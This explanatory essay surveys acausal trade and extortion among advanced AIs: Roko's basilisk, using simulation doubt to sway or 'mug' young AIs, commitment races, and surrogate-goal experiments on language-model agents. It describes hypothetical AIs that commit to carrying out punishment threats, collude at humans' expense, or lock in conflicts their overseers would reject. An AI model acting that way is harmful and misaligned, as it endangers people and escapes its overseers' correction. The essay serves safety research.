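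Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss threats in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay about whether groups with different moral views could reach a very good future through trade. They think the gains from trade could be enormous. For example, people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way while total utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they want. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The essay's arguments, including those about trade, led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

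Threats could wipe out these gains. In the essay's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources for projects he thinks are worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob likes, or refuse to produce it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think that threatening a specific harm generally gives her more leverage for the same sacrifice.

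People with good values could lose heavily even if nobody ever carries out a threat. Researchers at Forethought suspect that such people may be less willing to threaten others, so they could keep giving up resources under threat without gaining any by making threats, until they had lost most of what they had. There would be no torture, but most of a humane civilization's galaxies would be used for someone else's goals.

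The essay is about groups that can meet and sign contracts, which superintelligent AIs might make impossible to break. Even for these groups, the essay expresses doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. It notes that existing laws against blackmail and duress don't prohibit every threat that would destroy value, which suggests that it is hard to decide objectively which threats to prohibit. Agents that can never meet have no courts, so they would have to rely on shared norms like the ones Critch describes, and an agent that gains from extortion has a motive to ignore those norms.

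The main reply is that nobody gains by threatening an agent that predictably refuses to give in, so threats might disappear among agents who are good at refusing and predicting. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda proposes to study surrogate goals, which would make threats less harmful even if they continued. An agent adopts a surrogate goal to protect what it really cares about. For example, a civilization might build its AI to respond to threats to smash worthless tokens exactly as it would respond to threats to torture people. An extortionist that found the tokens easier to target would then threaten them instead, and if it carried out the threat, only tokens would be destroyed. But the civilization might still give in, and the extortionist would have to believe that the AI would really act to protect the tokens.

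Most people who have heard of acausal threats know them through Roko's basilisk. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't done all they could to help build it, because the expectation of punishment would make them work harder. Anyone who read the argument would become a target. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site for several years, which helped to make it famous. The standard reply is that by the time such an AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help, so punishing them would use resources and change nothing. An LDT agent might still punish them if their choices had depended on an accurate prediction of its policy, but no human can predict in such detail what a superintelligence that hasn't been designed yet will do. And if people would ignore the threat anyway,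 the AI gains nothing by adopting it. Because this reply relies on humans being poor predictors, it applies much less to threats between superintelligences that can model each other well.

### How little suffering it would take

Agents that predict each other perfectly would never need to carry out a threat, since the threatening agent would know in advance whether it would work. But in a very large universe, some agents will predict badly or commit themselves too early. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a small number of failures could matter a great deal.

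Forethought considers a future in which 1% of all resources go into carrying out the worst possible threats and the other 99% into good things. If a unit of resources can do as much harm as good, that future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of the best possible one, so threats reduce its value by only two percentage points. If harm weighs a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than no future at all. At that weight, spending about half a percent of resources on threats is enough to halve the future's value.

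Harm could weigh more than benefit for moral reasons, because many people think an hour of torture is worse than an hour of bliss is good. Terrible experiences might also take less matter and energy to produce than equally intense good ones. Or there might be a limit to how much value good things can add, but no such limit for bad things. On this view, once there are enough flourishing worlds, another million add almost nothing, but every additional tortured person counts in full. A vast future would easily reach that limit and then keep accumulating suffering that more good could not offset.

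This is worse than the loss of Earth because of its possible scale. An AI that destroys the planet kills at most about eight billion people. Greenblatt estimated that an AI could scan everyone and keep the digital copies for about a trillionth of its resources. At that rate, 0.01% of its resources would be enough for a hundred million times the present population. A commenter under the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda used the same 0.01% to show how easily the suffering in an intergalactic civilization could exceed all the suffering there has ever been on Earth. The commenter's examples were simulations of nature and extremely realistic video games, which could cause suffering without anyone wanting it.

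A commenter on the LessWrong post *Babyeater's dilemma* concludes that, for beings with human values, the potential losses from acausal trade "dramatically outweigh the potential gains", and warns that opening humanity to such trade would invite blackmail. This conclusion doesn't follow from scale alone, because computation that makes misery easy to create does the same for happiness. A classical utilitarian, who gives both equal weight, could accept the harm from a few failed threats in exchange for large gains from trade. The argument is much stronger for people who care most about preventing suffering, and for anyone who would rather have no future than risk a terrible one.

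The case for harm also depends on somebody having a motive to cause suffering. The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, reviewed the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda and found few plausible ways for cosmic suffering to arise. An AI that is indifferent to people might want them gone but would have no particular reason to make them suffer, and there is little reason to expect a cruel AI. The reviewer thought the most plausible exceptions were conflict and carrying out threats. This lends some support to the worry about acausal trade, because trade could give an indifferent AI a motive it would otherwise lack.

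Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most of the moral views they considered are sensitive to these threats, so people should try hard to prevent them, even if that requires some sacrifice. They admit that they haven't looked into the subject much. Little has been published about it, partly because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely and researchers are reluctant to spread their work. The lack of published work is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small, but it also means that few critics have tested the arguments that the danger is real.

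### Buyers who want people to suffer

Even without threats, people could be harmed if some distant agent wanted them to suffer. A commenter on Soares's post responded to the hope that charitable aliens would rescue people's stored minds by warning that other distant beings might also want a say in our fate. If other aliens had frightening moral views, nobody could say what they might want done to human bodies and minds.

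Such buyers might want to punish humans without enjoying cruelty. Imagine a civilization that believes any species reckless enough to build an AI it can't control deserves a thousand years of punishment. It predicts that a paperclipper has taken over Earth, and adopts the policy of making paperclips for the paperclipper if it scans the people there and punishes them for that long. The paperclipper has nothing against humans, but it accepts because it would gain more paperclips than it could make from the matter the punishment uses up. Without the trade, its victims would have died, which most of them would surely have preferred.

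A cruel buyer who wants digital copies punished might also have to offer far less than a kind one who wants people kept alive. By Greenblatt's figures, keeping digital copies could take as little as a thousandth of the resources an AI would need to preserve a living Earth. The two buyers needn't compete, because digital minds can be copied. The paperclipper could leave the original people in peace for one buyer and torment their copies for the other. To prevent this, kind civilizations would have to secure a promise that the AI will never harm any copy, by offering at least as much as it could get from the cruel ones.

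The best reply is that the sceptics' argument about kind outsiders also applies to cruel ones. A civilization that wanted as much suffering as possible could produce it at home without compensating a paperclipper. It would need to trade only if it wanted to punish the people of a particular Earth, as the civilization in the example does, or if it had run out of matter and could still offer a good trade. Soares doubts that many distant agents are interested in humans in particular, and that doubt should apply to hatred as well as affection.

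Trade could even reduce this kind of suffering. If a cruel civilization is already tormenting people in its own territory, others could offer it something in return for stopping. A commenter under the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda made a similar point about a single society. A small group strongly opposed to suffering may be able to eliminate most of it, because the majority has only a weak preference for the things that cause it. This works for video games whose players would accept unconscious characters, but not for buyers who want the suffering itself. Rewards for stopping cruelty also give other agents a reason to pretend to be cruel. Whether trade reduces suffering on balance depends on how common such values are and how many resources the agents who hold them control.

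### Giving away the universe

Matolcsi's plan relies on a young AI being unable to rule out that it is in a simulation, and other powers could exploit the same doubt. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi wrote that the first AI to take over might well follow something like causal decision theory (CDT) and might later get "mugged by outer gods", meaning that more powerful simulators could persuade it to give them whatever they wanted. This didn't trouble him, because he expected a young AI to think of its makers' simulations first, so humans would get their planet before anyone else made a claim. Greenblatt agreed that AIs that let simulations sway them like this might lose "all their stuff".

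People would lose little if this happened to a paperclipper, because it had already taken the universe from them. They would lose much more if the victim were an AI that shared their goals. Suppose such an AI has just taken charge of Earth, cares mainly that its people are safe and happy, and sees little value in additional galaxies. For every real AI like it, a distant power simulates nine others, complete with their people. Each simulation will end and its people will die unless their AI has irrevocably decided to use half of its universe for gold obelisks. The AI therefore thinks there is a 90% chance that it is simulated. Its people have only a 10% chance of surviving if it refuses and are certain to survive if it agrees, so it agrees. If it is the real one, its people lose half of everything they could have had, and the distant power only had to simulate nine small societies to take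 it.

The trick works on this AI because its values are easily satisfied. Having such values may make humans welcome neighbours, as Bostrom suggests, but it also makes an AI that serves humans easier to exploit. An AI that wanted as many flourishing people as possible would refuse, just as a paperclip maximiser would refuse to give up a universe to please its simulators.

Greenblatt thought it would be "kind of insane" for an AI that cares about the amount of resources to treat simulations this way, so he expected it to have a more sensible decision theory. He also accepted that humans shouldn't expect to be better than others at getting concessions out of a young AI, since others could use the same methods. Habryka denied that CDT is common even among humans, given how people respond to threats. He added that any attempt to fool young superintelligences would probably lead mature ones to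 retaliate. If he is right, distant muggers would risk being punished.

The simplest protection is for an AI to refuse any acausal deal until it has thought about the subject for a very long time. At Ord's rate, even 10,000 years without expanding at all would put only about two millionths of the reachable universe out of reach, and the AI could spread through space while it thought. But the choices of an agent that follows EDT can be evidence only about things it doesn't yet know, so the more it learns while waiting about what distant agents have done, the less it can hope to influence by cooperating. An AI might also fear that others will commit first and leave it with worse terms.

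Human supervision may not prevent such mistakes. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni consider AIs that sincerely try to do what their overseers want. Such an AI could still end up in conflicts that no overseer would approve of on reflection. Its designers might have chosen an architecture that can't make credible promises or handle private information well. It might unintentionally corrupt what its overseers want. Or a catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct it when it misunderstands them. One of the two lines of research that their series presents as most promising is work on bargaining, to keep well-meaning AIs from locking in catastrophic decisions. Clifton and his co-authors focus mostly on AIs that share a world. A bad policy towards distant agents might be even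 harder to catch, because overseers would never see how those agents reacted to it.

### Commitments that collide

Two agents who both want a deal can still fail to reach one if each demands too much. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) calls a conflict costly if there is some other outcome that all the agents involved would have preferred.

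The exchange of monuments and paperclips, in which an even swap gives each side 150 units instead of 100, can fail if both sides bind themselves to demanding more. Suppose a civilization descended from humans has bound itself to accept no less than 170. To meet that demand, the aliens would have to spend all their resources on the humans' goods while the humans keep a fifth of their own resources for themselves, which leaves the aliens with 120. This is still more than the 100 they would get on their own, so the humans expect them to give in. But the aliens have reasoned the same way and have also bound themselves to accept no less than 170. No deal can satisfy both, so each side is left with 100.

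So far, the humans have lost only what they might have gained, and they are no worse off than in a world without acausal trade. They are harmed if the commitments include punishments. Suppose each side has also committed to spending a tenth of its resources on whatever the other most hates if it doesn't get its way. Both carry out the threat and are left with 90. The humans also suffer a second loss, because a tenth of an alien universe now consists of suffering created to spite them. Agents this far apart can't destroy each other's planets and can only hurt each other through what they do at home, but that can still be terrible for anyone who cares about suffering.

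Clever agents don't necessarily avoid such outcomes. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) wrote their series partly to examine the assumption that sufficiently advanced AIs would work out how to avoid conflict. They argue that agents can prevent some conflicts if they can make credible promises and reveal private information. But there may be fundamental computational limits on both, and early competition between AIs might make it risky to adopt the technology that would help. Credible promises and openness also can't by themselves resolve conflicts that come from mismatched commitments, or from preferences such as spite, which is valuing another's loss for its own sake. A spiteful agent might prefer fighting to any available deal, in which case it wouldn't consider itself worse off for fighting.

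Agents could soften their commitments by making them conditional. The humans might demand 170 unless the aliens have made the same demand, in which case both accept the even swap. Clifton and colleagues list conditional commitments and bargaining protocols among the tools researchers could develop for this purpose. The two sides would still need to agree, without communicating, on what counts as the same demand and which swap is even. This is easy when both have 100 units, but much harder when one has a thousand times more or when they measure value in ways neither can translate.

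How much weight to give these arguments depends mostly on how likely and how large catastrophic conflicts are. Clifton and colleagues assume, without trying to prove it, that the expected losses are large enough to deserve attention. They expect people to disagree about the likelihood and size of such conflicts rather than about whether they are possible. They also note that AIs made better at cooperating might use the same skills to collude at humans' expense.

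## Whether advanced agents would give in to threats

Extortion is worth attempting only if the target might give in, so much of the case that acausal trade would harm humans depends on how advanced agents respond to threats. Soares and Yudkowsky expect them to refuse. In a 2022 post they worked on together, an imaginary critic proposes frightening a misaligned AI into handing over half its universe. Under this plan, humans in the few worlds where they survive would run huge numbers of copies of the AI and hold each copy's reward at zero if it was the kind of AI that refuses. Soares calls this a threat because the humans would be using resources only to make things worse for the AI. He argues that an LDT agent ignores threats because giving in invites more of them. He offers this as a "pretty-strong guess" about the agents that really exist, not as a theorem.

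### When a threat pays

Suppose a threatener gains 10 if its target complies, and loses 1 by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. If the target complies with probability p, the threatener's expected gain is 10p − (1 − p), so the threat is worth making only when p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to a threat encourages others to extort the target too, while successful bargaining doesn't encourage anyone to harm it. A paperclipper could refuse every threat and still accept planets in return for sparing Earth.

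Refusing is harder once a threat is in place. Suppose the target loses 10 if it complies and 100 if it is punished. A CDT agent complies if it is sure the threatener would otherwise punish it, unless it is worried about its reputation. An LDT agent compares policies instead. If its policy is to comply, anyone who can predict this has a reason to threaten it.

A policy of refusal can have exceptions. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends giving in with a probability just low enough that the threat still isn't worth making. With these numbers, the target could give in to almost one threat in eleven. But against a determined threatener, this would only reduce the target's expected loss from 100 to about 92.

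### Threateners who act regardless

Some agents might carry out a punishment whatever they expected the target to do, perhaps out of spite or because they committed to the threat before they understood whom they were dealing with. Suppose that every possible threatener would threaten a target known to yield, which would lose 10 each time. Only those who punish regardless would threaten a target known to refuse, which would lose 100 each time. Refusing is then better only if fewer than 10% of possible threateners would punish regardless.

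The limit falls as the harm grows. If the punishment would make the target lose 1,000, the limit is 1%. A civilization that cares enormously about preventing torture might therefore do better to yield even if very few threateners were stubborn.

An agent could yield only to stubborn threateners, but calculating agents could then make themselves stubborn or build agents that are. Commenters on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compared stubborn threateners to boulders. An LDT agent gets out of a boulder's way if doing so doesn't cause anyone to throw more boulders, and it probably doesn't regard the boulder as a threat at all. But Soares expects that other agents would "lobotomize themselves" and hide the traces if this let them take an AI's resources. He therefore thinks that an AI would ignore even a threatener who was too foolish to see that the threat wouldn't work.

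An agent could also disguise a threat as a preference. Soares imagines creatures who hurt anyone that doesn't help them and say that evolution made them this way. If evolved aliens are common, an AI that believed such stories could lose most of its universe. He leans towards thinking the AI would refuse here too, but he is less sure.

To tell whether a threatener's spite is real or faked, an agent has to know how the threatener came to be. Two agents in the same place could perhaps inspect each other's history, but distant agents can only estimate how often evolution produces real spite and how often somebody would find it useful to fake it. Soares's argument works if real spite is rare, but decision theory can't establish that it is.

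### Committing before looking

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes how even an agent with no spite could bind itself too early. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who won't retaliate and might give in, and cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others have already set up. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both drivers are agents of this kind, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each wants to commit before learning that the other has.

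This race depends on how much each agent has worked out about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that studies a distant civilization and discovers a commitment there has a reason to adapt to it, but if the agent binds itself before looking, the other side has to adapt instead. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining makes the race more intense, because agents can't bluff when others are predicting their thoughts, and they are under constant pressure to commit before thinking further.

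A firm policy of refusal might not put a stop to this. In the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 research plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a reader argued that it would. The plan's author, Anthony DiGiovanni, replied that threatening an agent with such a policy would be irrational only for someone who already knew the policy. A threatener who committed earlier, expecting the target to give in, would still be bound after learning otherwise. With the numbers above, the threatener would then lose 1 and the target 100.

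Refusing to give in to bullies can start a fight if the two sides disagree about what counts as bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide, after only a little thought, to punish anyone who demands too much. One judges demands by the Nash bargaining solution, the rule Treutlein favours. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the best result it could hope for. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

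For example, suppose two AIs have 90 galaxies to divide. The first wants as many as it can get, while the second has no use for more than 45. The Nash solution gives them 45 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 60 and the second 30, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum. If the first AI punishes anyone who leaves it with fewer than 60 and the second punishes anyone who leaves it with fewer than 45, each believing that it is only defending itself, they would need 105 galaxies to avoid punishment.

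One objection is that an AI clever enough to matter would foresee this. Kokotajlo answers that the reward for committing early pushes agents to commit before they are as wise as they could be. Another objection is that people rarely carry out terrible threats. He replies that an AI could bind itself just by changing its code, that others would find its commitment easier to believe than a person's, and that it may have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine how badly that could have gone if she had been able to commit to it.

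Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he is less confident than Yudkowsky that they have a good solution even in theory. Somewhat reassuringly, racing to commit is worthwhile only if enough of the agents who later learn of the commitment give in. If a successful threat gains 10 and a failed one loses 1, at least one in eleven must give in. But a young AI has to guess this share before it has learned much about other agents, and if it guesses too high, it may bind itself to threats that fail. The worst case for humans is that the AI making this mistake shares their values. Kokotajlo writes that if such an AI got into fights across the multiverse, people would wish they had built a paperclip maximizer instead.

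### Is it a threat or an offer?

An agent that refuses threats has to recognize them. A bank that will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage isn't making a threat in the relevant sense, because taking the house is in its interest once the payments stop. An owner who ignored the warning on principle would lose the house. To classify a demand, an agent has to compare what the other side says it will do with what the other side would have done if it weren't trying to influence anyone. People can reasonably disagree about that baseline.

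It is hard to say whether Matolcsi's plan to reward simulated AIs for sparing humans is a threat or an offer. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he denies that he is threatening them. He thinks most AIs would be glad that the simulators created extra copies of them, and a copy that harms people can still retire safely to a server. The AI is better off whatever it does than if it had never existed, so by that comparison the ten planets are an offer. A copy that the simulators interrupt does lose its universe, compared with being left to run. But that universe was only simulated, and interrupting the copy saves the simulators resources, so they aren't using up resources to hurt it.

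His terms for an AI that cares only about surviving are closer to a threat, because they tie its odds of survival to how it behaves. Even a 25% chance, the most it can get if it harms people needlessly, is better than never having existed. But if the simulators would otherwise have kept the AI on a server out of kindness, they are switching it off to influence AIs elsewhere. An AI that compared the terms with being kept on the server might refuse to be influenced.

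The answer also depends on how an AI counts its copies. If it adds up the lifetimes of all of them, each extra copy is a gain, however short its life. If it cares about how its average copy fares, the simulators harm it whenever they create a copy and then shut it down. The critic's plan in Soares's post would also harm only an AI that cares about the average, because copies with a reward of zero lower the average reward without changing the total.

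Humans who want such a bargain to work therefore have a practical reason to use rewards rather than punishments. An AI might comply with a punishment scheme if it mistook the scheme for an offer, but it would refuse a generous reward and destroy Earth if it mistook the reward for extortion. An offer of planets and a safe retirement is less likely to be mistaken for extortion than an offer of different odds of survival.

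### Redirecting threats

Surrogate goals, such as protecting worthless tokens, are meant to limit the damage when threats fail. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) explain the idea in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* with an example of two businesses. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob has instructed the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements, so she can threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success.

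If the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. To give her one, Bob could make the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against him, or have it care slightly more about the burnt money. He doesn't have to estimate how likely Alice was to threaten him, as he would if he wanted to pay her a fair sum to leave him alone.

The surrogate's benefit depends on what the target would have done anyway. In the earlier example, if 5% of possible threateners act regardless, the target does best to refuse and expects to lose 5, or nothing if all of those threateners accept the surrogate. If 20% act regardless, the target does best to yield, and it loses 10 with or without a surrogate. The target also can't start refusing just because the punishment has become harmless, since a threatener who predicted that would go back to threatening what the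 target really cares about.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals on language models using 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money. Instructing a model to treat the two alike worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, as did a three-step method. The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. Without the fresh conversation, the model could give in less often because it would know that nobody would be hurt.

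The experimenters also checked whether the models became too concerned about burning money in 1,216 situations without threats. With the three-step method, the probability of acting to save the money changed by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were already old by 2026. The results are also poor evidence about how advanced agents would respond to threats by default. In early trials, some models never gave in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The experimenters therefore rewrote the instructions to get more varied and sensible behaviour.

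The purpose of a surrogate goal would be harder to hide from a superintelligence than from a language model in a fresh conversation. For the goal to deflect threats, a superintelligence that understood its purpose would have to care about the surrogate anyway, or be unable to stop acting as if it did, and distant threateners would have to predict this. They would also need a substitute threat that takes no more resources than the original. A paperclipper that threatens to run a trillion miserable minds could perhaps threaten to run a meaningless computation of the same size instead. But some threats have no simple substitute. Oesterheld and colleagues mention threats that involve a third party, and threats whose targets can take countermeasures, such as running positive advertisements, that would make no sense against a threat to burn money.

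### Keeping the contest and reducing the damage

Surrogate goals are an example of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called safe Pareto improvements in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true whatever strategies the agents would have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a rule that replaces each agent's original program with a new one. The new programs must leave each agent at least as well off for every possible pair of original programs, and must leave somebody better off for at least one pair.

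*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this works in a version of Chicken. The second player has an extra option, to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose it freely, because swerving is always better. But before they play, the two can agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that what they write will determine what they do.

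| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. Every payoff in the new game is half the original plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as in the original game and should write down what they would have done in it. Each ends up at least as well off in every case, and they never have to agree on who would have won.

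This isn't always possible. Without the option to concede, every outcome except the crash has a total payoff of 6, and no scheme of payments between the players is a safe improvement. They could still gain if an outsider paid them in advance for whatever they would save by avoiding a crash, but agents who can never meet would have trouble finding such an outsider. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use.

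DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study a method called renegotiation, which is closer to acausal trade because each agent's program can respond to the other's. Each agent keeps its original demands. If these lead to conflict and both agents renegotiate, each proposes outcomes it prefers to the conflict, and they accept one if their proposals match. They might agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Under certain assumptions, each agent would choose to take part, and neither would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. In the earlier example, the humans and aliens both insisted on 170, punished each other and were left with 90 each. Either side would have had 120 if it had conceded, so renegotiation would guarantee both at least 120.

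Those assumptions are hard for distant agents to meet. Each must know not just what the other's commitment is, but how it would have responded to different commitments. Otherwise, an agent that expects renegotiation to soften any conflict might raise its demands, much as a driver with good insurance might take more risks. DiGiovanni (2026) therefore plans to look for ways to ensure that an agent demands no more than it would have if the other side had refused to renegotiate. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied commitments that others can verify only afterwards in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, but agents separated by the cosmic horizon can't verify each other's commitments even then.

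Advanced AIs also may not keep these options open. DiGiovanni expects them to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that an early AI or its developers could rule these improvements out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, and his *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how to test whether they make commitments that would rule out these options.

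### If most agents refuse and some don't

It would be good for humans if nearly all advanced agents refused to give in to threats. Agents could still offer an AI something in return for sparing Earth, but few would have any reason to create human minds as hostages. If a sizeable minority gave in, however, the hostages could be worse off than if every agent gave in.

Suppose threateners can't tell in advance which civilizations would give in, and that a threatener gains 10 units when a target gives in and loses 1 when it punishes a refusal. If 5% of targets would give in, a threatener gains 0.5 per threat on average and loses 0.95, so calculating agents don't make any threats. If 10% would, it gains 1 and loses 0.9, so they threaten everyone. Nine out of ten targets then refuse, and threateners who have committed to punishing refusals do so each time. If every target gave in, humane civilizations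 would lose a great deal of wealth, but nobody would have to torture the hostages.

Better prediction would help, because threateners would threaten only those who would give in. But a threatener could use the same hostages against many civilizations at once. If ten civilizations care about the hostages and each independently has a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one gives in is about 9.6%, which is just enough to make the threat worthwhile. That chance would be lower if the ten reasoned alike and so tended to make the same choice, as LDT agents might.

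Refusing threats mainly protects the wealth of whoever refuses. A civilization descended from humans could keep nearly all its galaxies by refusing, but if a threatener has already committed to carrying out its threat, the people it holds still suffer. Surrogate goals could protect those people, but only if other civilizations that care about people adopt such goals too. To influence a civilization without a surrogate goal, a threatener still has to threaten real minds, and if that civilization refuses, any resulting suffering also matters to every other civilization that cares about people.

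## What distant agents would offer, and how that decides the estimate

If nearly all advanced agents refuse threats, the effect of acausal trade on humans depends mostly on what distant agents want and what they would offer to get it. People who agree about much else disagree about this. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded around mid-2025, Shlegeris and Greenblatt both take the existence of other universes very seriously and think humans might be living in a simulation. But they rank acausal trade quite differently among the factors that could do most to change how the long-run future turns out.

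### Two rankings

Shlegeris thought the most important factor was how humans will decide what to do with the future. He was unsure whether acausal trade and failures of acausal coordination tied with it or came second, but settled on third, above the question of which humans end up in control. Greenblatt also ranked how humans decide first. He put misaligned AI second and who holds power third, without much confidence in that order, and ranked acausal trade lower, among many other things that could go wrong.

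Shlegeris said this surprised him. Greenblatt replied that it was "probably fine" and that he didn't know what could go wrong, then called that overstated. He said more carefully that his uncertainty about how bad acausal trade could get doesn't account for much of the variation in how the future goes. He added that acausal trade might still be important to work on. Neither man was very confident in his ranking.

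A factor that could make the future either much better or much worse would rank highly in these rankings even if the two possibilities balanced, so a high place doesn't mean that acausal trade is bad on average.

In the same conversation, Greenblatt estimated that about 1/200 of all the resources anyone ends up using, in this universe and others, will go to "optimized suffering", which presumably means matter arranged to produce as much suffering as possible. He called this conclusion pretty depressing but didn't explain how he calculated the figure. The estimate covers suffering from every source, including agents who enjoy cruelty and cause suffering without any trade, so we can't use it to tell how much suffering acausal trade causes or prevents.

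How bad 1/200 would be depends on how good everything else is. Greenblatt guessed that if humans stay in control, remain basically sane and live in countries about as democratic as France, they will achieve 10–20% of the value that separates a paperclipper's universe from the best possible one. If all other resources did that well, the suffering would cancel out the good if a unit of resources could do about 20 to 40 times as much harm as the most good it could do. Paperclippers probably control many universes and add no good, so the ratio needed would be lower.

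Greenblatt also described Soares and Yudkowsky's views as he understood them second-hand. He thought they considered acausal trade very unlikely to go badly, for reasons he didn't quite understand, and expected humans to realize most of the achievable value if they avoid an AI takeover. Soares's own writing supports the claim about value. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares (2022) considers a future in which humans can aim a superintelligence at whatever they would ideally want. Six outcomes on his scale fall short of 95% of the future's potential value. He gives each less than a 0.5% chance, which makes less than 3% for all six, including any that extortion might bring about.

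### A simple model

A simple model can show which of these disagreements matter most, using illustrative numbers that nobody has proposed as estimates. In the model, a misaligned AI has taken over Earth, and saving everyone now alive counts as a benefit of 1. There is a 20% chance that distant agents make a payment that saves them, and a 1% chance that a distant agent's purchase or threat causes harm five times as large as that benefit. The expected effect of trade is then 0.20 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = +0.15. If the harm were 20 times as large as the benefit, the expected effect would be zero, and if it were any larger, the expected effect would be negative.

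An offer counts only if it changes what the AI does. If the AI would have spared people for its own reasons in 60% of takeovers, offers can change the outcome only in the other 40%. If distant agents offer enough in half of all takeovers, regardless of the AI's own motives, they change the outcome in half of that 40%, which gives the 20% in the example.

The next table shows how the result changes under assumptions that lean towards each of the main views.

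| Assumption | Chance of effective payment | Benefit | Chance of effective harm | Damage | Expected effect | Damage at which the effect is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 1 | 1% | 5 | +0.15 | 20 |
| Distant civilizations readily pay for human survival | 60% | 1 | 0.1% | 5 | +0.595 | 600 |
| Distant agents hardly deal in humans at all | 0.5% | 1 | 0.05% | 5 | +0.0025 | 10 |
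| Compromise and shared norms work well | 20% | 4 | 0.1% | 5 | +0.795 | 800 |
| Threats and cruel buyers are a serious danger | 20% | 1 | 5% | 100 | −4.8 | 4 |

If distant agents hardly make deals involving humans, the effect is tiny, but it becomes negative at a lower level of damage than in the starting example, because the assumed ratio of effective payments to effective harms in this row is ten to one instead of twenty to one. Anyone who doubts that distant agents will buy rescues therefore has to ask whether the same doubts apply to buying harm. If the chance of an effective payment fell to 0.5% while the chance of harm stayed at 1%, trade would be bad for humans if the harm were more than half as bad as saving everyone is good.

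Someone can also think acausal trade is probably fine and still expect large losses from it. They might be 90% sure that the chance of effective harm is only 0.1%, but think there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the subject and the chance of harm is 10%. Their overall probability of harm is then 1.09%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

The model also suggests how two people could accept the same probabilities and still rank acausal trade as differently as Shlegeris and Greenblatt do. With damage of 20, its expected effect is zero, but its variance (the average squared distance from the expected effect) is 0.20 × 1² + 0.01 × 20² = 4.2. The 1% chance of harm accounts for 95% of that. With damage of 5, the variance is only about 0.43. So someone who put the damage at 20 instead of 5 would calculate about ten times as much variance from the same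 probabilities.

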